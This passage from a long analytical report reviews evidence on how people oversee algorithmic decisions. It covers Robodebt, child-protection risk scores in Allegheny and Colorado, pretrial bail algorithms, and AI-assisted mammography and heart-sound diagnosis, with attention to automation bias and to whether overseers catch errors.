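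Australian ministers and officials defended Robodebt as a way to protect public money, noting that averaging was an established practice and that recipients had a chance to correct the figures. A government is entitled to recover real overpayments, and investigating every mismatch by hand would have required far more staff. But lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the legislation, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention this. Much of the promised efficiency came from no longer asking employers what they had paid, which could have shown whether a debt existed.

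## Child protection and bail in the United States: when people overrule a risk score

Polish counsellors changed so few profiles that their corrections could hardly have affected the overall results. In the United States, child protection workers and bail judges overrule risk scores much more often, so researchers have been able to study the effects. Workers who screen reports of child abuse seem to have made good use of their power to overrule the scores. In the one city where researchers compared bail judges with the algorithm they overruled, nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm.

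### A call to the hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, records about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The county cannot investigate them all. A child may die if a worker dismisses a call that needed investigation, but an investigation is a heavy burden on a family that has done nothing wrong.

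In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how it works. A call worker hears the allegation and can look up the family in the county's records, which include past child welfare cases and criminal history. The tool uses such records in two models, which estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely each is to be the subject of a further call. It converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case.

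The worker then decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending an investigator, or to screen it out. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool displays the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite this label, the worker can still screen the call out if a supervisor approves. A worker who wants to investigate a family with a low score needs no such approval, so the county made it harder to overrule a high score than a low one.

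### Wrong scores that nobody intended

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros where the records contained other values, so the tool could miss part of a family's history when calculating a score. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. Researchers could not ethically show workers false scores on purpose in child abuse cases, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how workers respond to them.

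The researchers recalculated the score each call should have received and compared it with the one shown on the screen. They excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation, because the worker had no decision to make. This left 11,802 cases up to December 2017.

Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they investigated more families with high scores and fewer with low or moderate ones. The share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among families whose correct score would have given them the mandatory label.

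They did not simply follow the score, however. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families it visited, compared with 15 percent of the other families it visited in that range.

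Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and they investigated overestimated families noticeably less often only in the top range. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those where the label was wrong, so they overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34 percent of the correct ones. If wrong labels were rare, an overseer who overrode wrong and correct labels at such similar rates would add more errors than they removed. But overriding a correctly calculated label is not necessarily a mistake, because the label can still lead to the wrong decision. For example, a call about a family with a long history may describe no abuse.

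De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the success of the workers mainly to the information available to them. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even where the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff hired later, without that experience, would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation that listed the false zeros might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to check the records.

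It is less clear whether workers noticed the errors. A worker who relied on the records would investigate riskier families more often without realising that a score was wrong. Among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they were shown, but they had investigated fewer of these families before they had the tool. Having a score to discuss may have made workers read the records more carefully, and a later trial in Colorado offers some support for this explanation.

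Like the Polish counsellors, Allegheny's workers had to do extra work to overrule the computer, but they overruled it much more often. Extra work alone therefore doesn't make people rubber-stamp a computer's recommendations.

### What workers did to the racial gap

After Allegheny introduced the tool, workers investigated Black children slightly less often and white children slightly more often. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that following the tool's predictions would have led to racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding predictions that were wrong.

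The results are compatible, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers before and after the tool was introduced, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool alone. The tool may have changed the racial gap very little because workers did not pass on its bias. This would be much better than the result of the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, where professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

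A narrower gap in investigations doesn't prove that children are safer, because the gap would also shrink if workers overlooked more Black children who were in danger. To rule this out, researchers need to know what happened to the children afterwards.

### The trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children, and they linked it to statewide hospital records. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and decide unanimously which families to investigate. The team could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the households, chosen at random, and no score for the rest. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group.

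The score predicted how likely a child was to be removed to foster care within two years. The likelihood was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. As in Allegheny, the tool did not use the new allegation. The Colorado county had no mandatory label, and teams didn't have to consult the score. They still mentioned it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

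Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The evidence for this difference is moderate (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no significant difference in how often families were reported again or children were removed from home.

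Teams achieved this without investigating more families or concentrating on those with high scores. They investigated about 30 percent of families in both groups, and a family with a score of 20 was hardly more likely to get a visit than one with a score of 5. But they made better choices about which families to investigate. Among children who were not investigated, those in the group with scores later had fewer harmful hospital visits, which suggests that teams got better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in that group, compared with about 6 percent in the other.

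The teams' notes may help explain why. When workers could see a score, they wrote slightly more about who had custody, about siblings, and about what was new in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on whether the latest report indicated a change for the worse. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

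The trial randomised whether social workers had the tool, so it provides good evidence that they do better with a score than without one. It had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone, because state law did not permit this. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had selected the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom workers investigated but the algorithm would not have selected would have been just as well off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. Even so, under plausible assumptions about the benefit of a visit, workers with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in their abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is somewhat stronger than this estimate supports.

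They also estimated that a rule like Allegheny's, forcing an investigation of every high-scoring family, would probably have brought little further benefit. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered much more harm than average. Such children suffered only a little more than average when teams had the tool, because the teams had already picked out most of those in danger.

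The fairness results are promising but imprecise. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by at least half when teams had the score, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar scores, while the rates were about equal for teams with the score. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest subgroup in this comparison had about 23. There is firmer evidence that people restrained the algorithm for other groups, since workers investigated significantly fewer Hispanic and low-income children than the algorithm would have selected on its own.

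### A judge with a score in Dane County

After an arrest, an American judge takes only minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home until trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), more than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors.

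Imai and colleagues tested this instrument in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they randomised whether the judge received it. The judge can release a defendant without payment on a "signature bond" or impose cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out of jail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported preliminary results in which the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it could not show how much judges differ in their use of a score. Judges in a larger court system differed a great deal.

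### Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done

Ideally, researchers would evaluate a judge's overrides by comparing the defendants the judge released with those the algorithm would have released. But they face the selection problem, because they cannot observe whether someone the judge detained but the algorithm would have released would have missed a court date or committed a new crime.

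Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them get into trouble. An algorithm would also release 80: 70 of the people the judge released, of whom 8 got into trouble, and 10 people the judge detained. The algorithm's total would be 8 if none of those 10 got into trouble and 18 if they all did. Since the judge's total of 12 falls within that range, it is impossible to tell from the court's records whether the algorithm would have done better or worse.

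Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases reach judges roughly at random. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the people whom only lenient judges release tell us something about the people whom strict judges detain. The method has three steps.

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below a certain cutoff, and record how often each judge releases them and how many of those released get into trouble. Suppose judges who release 70 percent see trouble in 10 percent of cases, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 12 percent.
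2. Extend the trend to an imaginary judge who releases all of them. In this example, the rate would be 13 percent, which is an estimate of how the algorithm would do if it released everyone below the cutoff.
3. Choose the cutoff so that the algorithm releases as many people as the judge being assessed, and compare the two rates.

The third step keeps the comparison fair by matching the release rates. A judge who believes that fewer people should be in jail will release more of them and see more trouble, but this reflects the judge's values rather than skill. At equal release rates, a judge can do worse than the algorithm only by choosing the wrong people to release. The second step is the weak point because it assumes that the trend continues as expected. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend in several ways, including one that stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated bounds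 for the rest, and got similar results.

Child protection agencies have a related problem, because they learn most about the families they visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues could count opened cases only among families that someone had investigated. Grimon and Mills largely avoided the problem by using hospital records, which show a child's injuries whether or not a social worker visited the family.

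### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The judges' overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random when to override it.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so override rates could not have identified them. The two groups also had similar experience and political affiliations, and released similar numbers of people. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

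The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants without reducing misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

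A policy based on the average judge would therefore restrict all judges and lose the benefit of the best ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on the relevant facts, and restricting the least skilled judges if training fails. Both measures require a court to assess individual judges, which most courts would struggle to do using only each judge's own cases.

### In Kentucky, the county mattered more than the score

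A recommendation to release more people can also have unequal effects if some judges ignore it. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already received these risk levels, and the way they were calculated did not change, so researchers can estimate the effect of the recommendation itself.

Reformers had hoped for a large effect. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the tool in every case. It rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent. Judges changed how they set bail, but not equally for everyone.

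In the 2024 version of Albright's paper, which covers about 142,000 cases, the recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by an estimated 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, after accounting for risk scores. Before the change, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had been about equally likely to avoid money bail.

Most of the racial difference arose between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A court that audited its judges one at a time might therefore find little wrong with any of them, even though the statewide gap had widened. The outline of Albright's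 2025 version does not include the section on race, so this finding rests on the earlier draft.

The 2025 version also refines the overall estimate. Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the new law required judges to consider them, so the scores may explain part of the change. For cases near the cutoff, Albright now estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent. The recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, so Albright suspects that it made them less afraid of being blamed. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that created it.

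The recommendation seems to have made judges more lenient partly by making them less answerable for the outcome, which would be awkward for anyone who relies on judges for accountability.

### Why overruling helped in one setting and often hurt in the other

The studies do not all compare the same things, and some of the contrast between social workers and judges comes from this.

| Study | What was compared | What counted as success |
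|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, Allegheny | Workers' responses to correct and faulty scores | Decisions closer to the correct score |
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Teams with and without a score | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | Judges and the algorithm at equal release rates | Fewer missed court dates and new arrests |
| Albright, Kentucky | Bail before and after the recommendation | None; the paper measures how far judges followed it |

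People have more room to improve on an algorithm when it predicts something other than what the organisation wants to achieve. The mid-Atlantic algorithm predicted roughly the outcome on which Angelova and colleagues judged its performance. The Colorado algorithm predicted foster care, but the aim was to prevent injuries, and a high risk of foster care does not mean that a visit is likely to help. Some high-scoring families had already received a visit within the past year, so another might have achieved little. If Grimon and Mills had graded the teams on how well their choices matched the predicted risk of foster care, the teams would have appeared to perform very poorly.

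Social workers also had an advantage over the tool because they knew what the caller had just reported, which was not among its inputs. The Colorado county deliberately kept those inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own contribution mattered. Judges had extra information too, but much of it was misleading, and few judges could tell which parts were useful. Extra information helps an overseer only if it predicts the outcome and the overseer gives it roughly the right weight.

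Feedback may matter as well, though the evidence is thinner. Judges learn to fear releasing the wrong person because they may read about it in the newspaper, whereas they never find out if they detained someone wrongly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

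Child protection workers face a similar imbalance, since a death after a dismissed call is far more visible than an unnecessary visit. They may learn more from ordinary cases, because investigators report what they find and many families are reported again. But Grimon and Mills found no sign that teams improved during the trial, so the idea that these workers get better feedback is still a guess.

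The Colorado workers also had to persuade their colleagues, while a judge decides alone. A team might correct a member who gives too much weight to an out-of-state address. Grimon and Mills think group discussion contributed to the benefits, and they found that larger teams reduced some disparities more. But they had no individual decision-makers for comparison.

### Is accuracy the right test for a judge?

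Some would object to grading judges on their predictions, because a defendant has a claim to a decision about their own case and a score only describes how people with similar records have behaved. They would say that a judge who considers the person and departs from the score has done the job properly, even if judges who do so make slightly more mistakes.

Bail law weakens this objection. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only those characteristics of a defendant that are relevant to the risk of missing court or being arrested again. They must not, for example, detain someone for refusing to admit guilt. Predicting risk accurately is therefore a large part of the judge's duty to the defendant. It is also hard to see how an override that is no better than a coin toss respects anyone as an individual. For example, a judge who jails a low-risk defendant because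 of an alarming case involving someone else is not judging that defendant individually.

The best judges in the study appear to have been accurate while also paying attention to individual circumstances. They were more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail, and said they gave more weight to mental health and ability to pay. This suggests that a court can take people's circumstances seriously without making worse predictions.

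The objection is stronger against the recommendation than against the prediction. A score can estimate that 15 percent of similar defendants will miss court, but someone still has to decide whether that risk justifies jail, and reasonable people will disagree. In Dane County, the preliminary analysis suggested that the assessment's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless the county gave great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. A judge who releases more people than such an assessment recommends may simply value liberty more. Angelova and colleagues allow for this by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate.

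None of these bail studies measured whether defendants could explain their circumstances, understood the decision or could challenge it. A judge might meet all three conditions and still predict badly, or might predict well after only a brief phone call with a court official.

### Use of the tools by 2026

The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022. But in the February 2026 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills report that other agencies have adopted similar tools since their trial, and mention counties in Colorado, Pennsylvania and California.

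*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that most courts now use risk scores to help judges assess defendants before trial. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges differ in their responses.

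## Medical diagnosis: whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Hospitals can often learn whether a diagnosis was right, whereas a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and many of the cancers that a screening clinic misses come to light within a few years. Medicine therefore offers some of the best data on what happens when people and AI share a decision. In Sweden and Germany, breast screening found more cancers when radiologists used AI than when they didn't. This result doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, and experiments in which researchers planted errors are much less encouraging.

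### Screening with AI in Sweden and Germany

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and recall the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. Nearly all the scans are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 either to this standard double reading or to screening with an AI system. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI procedure. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the scan before turning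 on the marks. They were also instructed to recall every woman whose scan was among the riskiest 1 percent, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they always made the final decision.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged 57 percent of scans as normal. If a radiologist using the viewer judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change their mind or reject the alert. If either radiologist suspected cancer, a conference of radiologists decided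 whether to recall the woman.

In the table, a false alarm is a recall that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. The PRAIM rates are estimates that adjust for differences between the groups.

| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
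| False alarms per 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.5 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, 29 percent more than the 262 found without it, and raised 772 false alarms compared with 765. They also did 44 percent fewer readings, because most scans needed only one reader. In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists using AI found about 18 percent more cancers than those working without it. The workflow didn't reduce the number of readings, but radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other scan.

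MASAI is the stronger study because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. In PRAIM, radiologists chose which women had AI-supported screening, and some used the AI viewer to read scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis. The recall rate was higher with AI before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly lower after it. They checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but the claim about recalls depends on it. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

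### What two years of follow-up added

Researchers also count interval cancers to assess how many cancers screening missed. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group and 93 in the other group.

The press presented this as a success. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) and Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* both describe a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers. However, the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20 percent, the limit the researchers had set. That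 is still useful to know, because the method needs little more than half the readings.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5 percent (338 of 420 cancers) compared with 73.8 percent (262 of 355) without AI. The AI group also had 65 more known cancers in total, although two randomly chosen groups of the same size should develop about the same number. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women considerably, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a drawback of screening. Later screening rounds should help show which is more common.

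### Radiologists with AI compared with radiologists alone

MASAI provides good evidence that radiologists in that programme do better with this AI than without it, and PRAIM's results also suggest this. Neither study had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. To find out whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, researchers would need to know which outputs were wrong and how they responded to them.

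In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the 655 women whose scans the AI put in the riskiest group, so they dismissed about 400 warnings despite instructions to take them seriously. Recalling everyone with a risk score of 10 would have brought back 3,800 women instead of 1,110. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final say. This is convincing for the software as it was set up, but a clinic that let the AI decide would raise the threshold for a recall. A fair comparison would let the AI recall as many women as the radiologists did, just as judges and an algorithm were compared at equal release rates. It would also count the cancers among the roughly 400 women whose warnings the radiologists dismissed, which the 2025 analysis came too early to do.

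The more dangerous error is a low score for a woman who has cancer. In the Swedish workflow, a low score removes the second radiologist and leads the remaining one to expect a normal scan. The researchers deliberately created that expectation as part of a "beneficial bias", meant to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk scans and less likely to overlook cancer on high-risk ones. Eisemann and colleagues similarly write that a normal tag may "exploit automation bias". Under the AI Act, providers are supposed to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, yet these workflows make use of it. Using this bias makes sense when the score is right, as it nearly always is, but it leaves the patient with less protection when the score is wrong. When Transpara, the software used in the Swedish workflow, failed to analyse 342 scans, the clinics gave them the standard reading,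 but clinics get no such warning when a score is wrong.

PRAIM comes closest to counting the AI errors that radiologists caught. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer.

The safety net instead had the software check the radiologist. It displayed 2,233 alerts on scans that a radiologist had just judged normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although another radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some. Even so, the study documents far more cases of AI correcting a radiologist than the reverse.

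These counts don't give a detection rate, because some scans tagged normal may contain cancers nobody has noticed yet. It is also unclear whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years of follow-up.

The software also rated the scans in the group without AI, and radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans it considered normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000 scans, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. This difference would be expected if the normal tag made radiologists less careful. But radiologists in both groups sent about 5 percent of these scans to a conference, so the tag does not seem to have made them less likely to raise a suspicion. Because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose which viewer to use, the difference may not reflect any effect of the tag.

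Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans with a normal tag. Screening with AI would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than screening without it, instead of 17.6 percent more, and recalls would have fallen by 15 percent. On these figures, people add very little by reading such scans when the software works properly. A better reason to keep people reading them is that the software could malfunction and tag cancers as normal, but how much this protects patients depends on whether a clinician would notice the malfunction. Gommers told ecancer that MASAI does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every scan.

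### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

Researchers cannot ethically feed errors into real screening, so they use old scans to test whether clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. These categories are the standard way to classify breast imaging findings, and they help determine the patient's next step. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the most experienced group of radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience.

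| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated a scan as more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic could lead to needless tests.

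Radiologists also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions (middle column). The inexperienced group corrected 19.8 percent of the wrong suggestions and changed 20.3 percent of the right ones to wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at recognising a wrong suggestion. The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 percent and introduced errors in 17.7 percent. By the arithmetic in the opening section, a reviewer with these rates reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than 28 percent of cases. It was wrong in 30 percent of the 40 test cases, so this group made slightly fewer errors than the AI. If the AI had been wrong in 5 percent of cases, review at the same rates would have increased errors from 50 to about 195 per 1,000 scans.

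That calculation is stricter than clinical practice, because two radiologists can disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories without any consequence for the patient. The last column also understates how often radiologists rejected wrong suggestions, since a radiologist could reject one and still choose another wrong category. The experiment compared cases with right and wrong suggestions, so it cannot show how well the same radiologists would have done without any suggestion.

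### A heart-sound classifier that slowly failed

A newer experiment did measure unassisted performance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, to 90, 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last block they also paired each recording with the picture of a different one, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

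Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Researchers call this second procedure cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI.

In the first block, participants classified 81 percent of the sounds correctly, compared with the AI's 90 percent. Only one output in the block was wrong, so they must have overturned roughly a tenth or more of the correct ones. Their accuracy fell as the AI's did. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, which means they rejected many of its errors, but worse than people who had not yet seen its answer. In the last block, where every output was wrong, their accuracy fell to 58 percent. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they caught 58 percent of the AI's errors.

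Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, 52 percent of the final answers from participants who judged first were correct, compared with 65 percent among those who saw the AI's answer first. Participants who judged first gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their unassisted accuracy stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so they had not become tired or careless. With 24 people in each group, the gap in that one block could be chance, so it is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. Other experiments with this method have had different results, which are covered in the section on changes to review.

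Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants gave up correct answers because, when they disagreed with a system that was supposedly 96 percent accurate, they doubted themselves first. Their confidence in their initial judgment had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop clearly until the fourth. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Anyone who had realised what was happening in the last block could have got every answer right by reversing the AI's.

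The paper proposes two standards for successful oversight. People with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Participants did no better than the AI alone when it was good, and they did worse than people without AI when it was bad. In MASAI, where the software worked, radiologists using it clearly met the second standard, but nobody tested whether they did better than the AI alone.

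Clinicians can also err by disregarding AI when it is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability and flagged no patient with mild disease or none. With its help, the cardiologists became faster and more consistent, but their misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly. Most of their errors were in cases where one of the usual measurements looked less alarming. They kept making these errors although the AI pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a warning to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped. They may have distrusted a conclusion they couldn't trace.

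### Whether planted errors are a fair test

A radiologist could object that no hospital would buy software that is wrong in 30 percent of cases, let alone all of them, and that the accuracy of real systems doesn't collapse within 40 patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the mammography experiment's comparison sound but similarly warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong.

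The objection is right about the amount of harm. In PRAIM, radiologists found about one cancer for every 7,700 exams the AI tagged as normal. Even if they missed several for each one they found, accepting every normal tag would harm far fewer patients than the experiments might suggest.

It is much less convincing as a reason to think that clinicians catch a larger *share* of the errors. Someone who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases has plenty of opportunity to become suspicious, while someone who sees one in several thousand is more likely to develop learned carelessness. The high error rates in the experiments also made it easier for overseers to do more good than harm. Abrupt failure should also be easier to spot than gradual failure, yet most participants didn't report noticing when the heart-sound classifier went from good to useless in a single sitting, with mismatched pictures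 at the end. A system that lost a few points of accuracy over a year, for example because a hospital had bought new scanners, would show them fewer signs of failure.

Clinicians at work have advantages that they lacked in the experiments. They can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could kill someone. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Clinicians also have months to learn a system's weaknesses. Hernström and colleagues think that MASAI's radiologists learned from the results of women they had recalled, which may be one reason why the gain in cancers found rose from 20 percent among the first 80,000 women to 29 percent in the whole trial. But radiologists get this feedback mostly about women they recalled. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a cancer, the radiologist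 may hear about it two years later or not at all. Schlicker and colleagues point out that fatigue, time pressure and competing tasks probably make oversight harder in a clinic than in a quiet room.

These experiments all found that clinicians' accuracy falls when the AI is wrong, even if they could have judged correctly by themselves. That finding is harder to dismiss than the detection rates, which are not reliable estimates for any hospital. A clinic that uses a well-tested system can truthfully tell patients that radiologists find more cancers with it, but it has too little evidence to promise them that a doctor will catch the AI's mistakes.

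Hospitals and providers may also be better placed than individual doctors to catch a malfunction. One doctor sees only a few wrong outputs, each of which could be an ordinary disagreement, while a hospital or provider can track thousands and notice that the share of abnormal results has suddenly halved. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that clinicians may need to share accountability with hospitals and providers. This would also make clinicians less likely to become "liability sponges".

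### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

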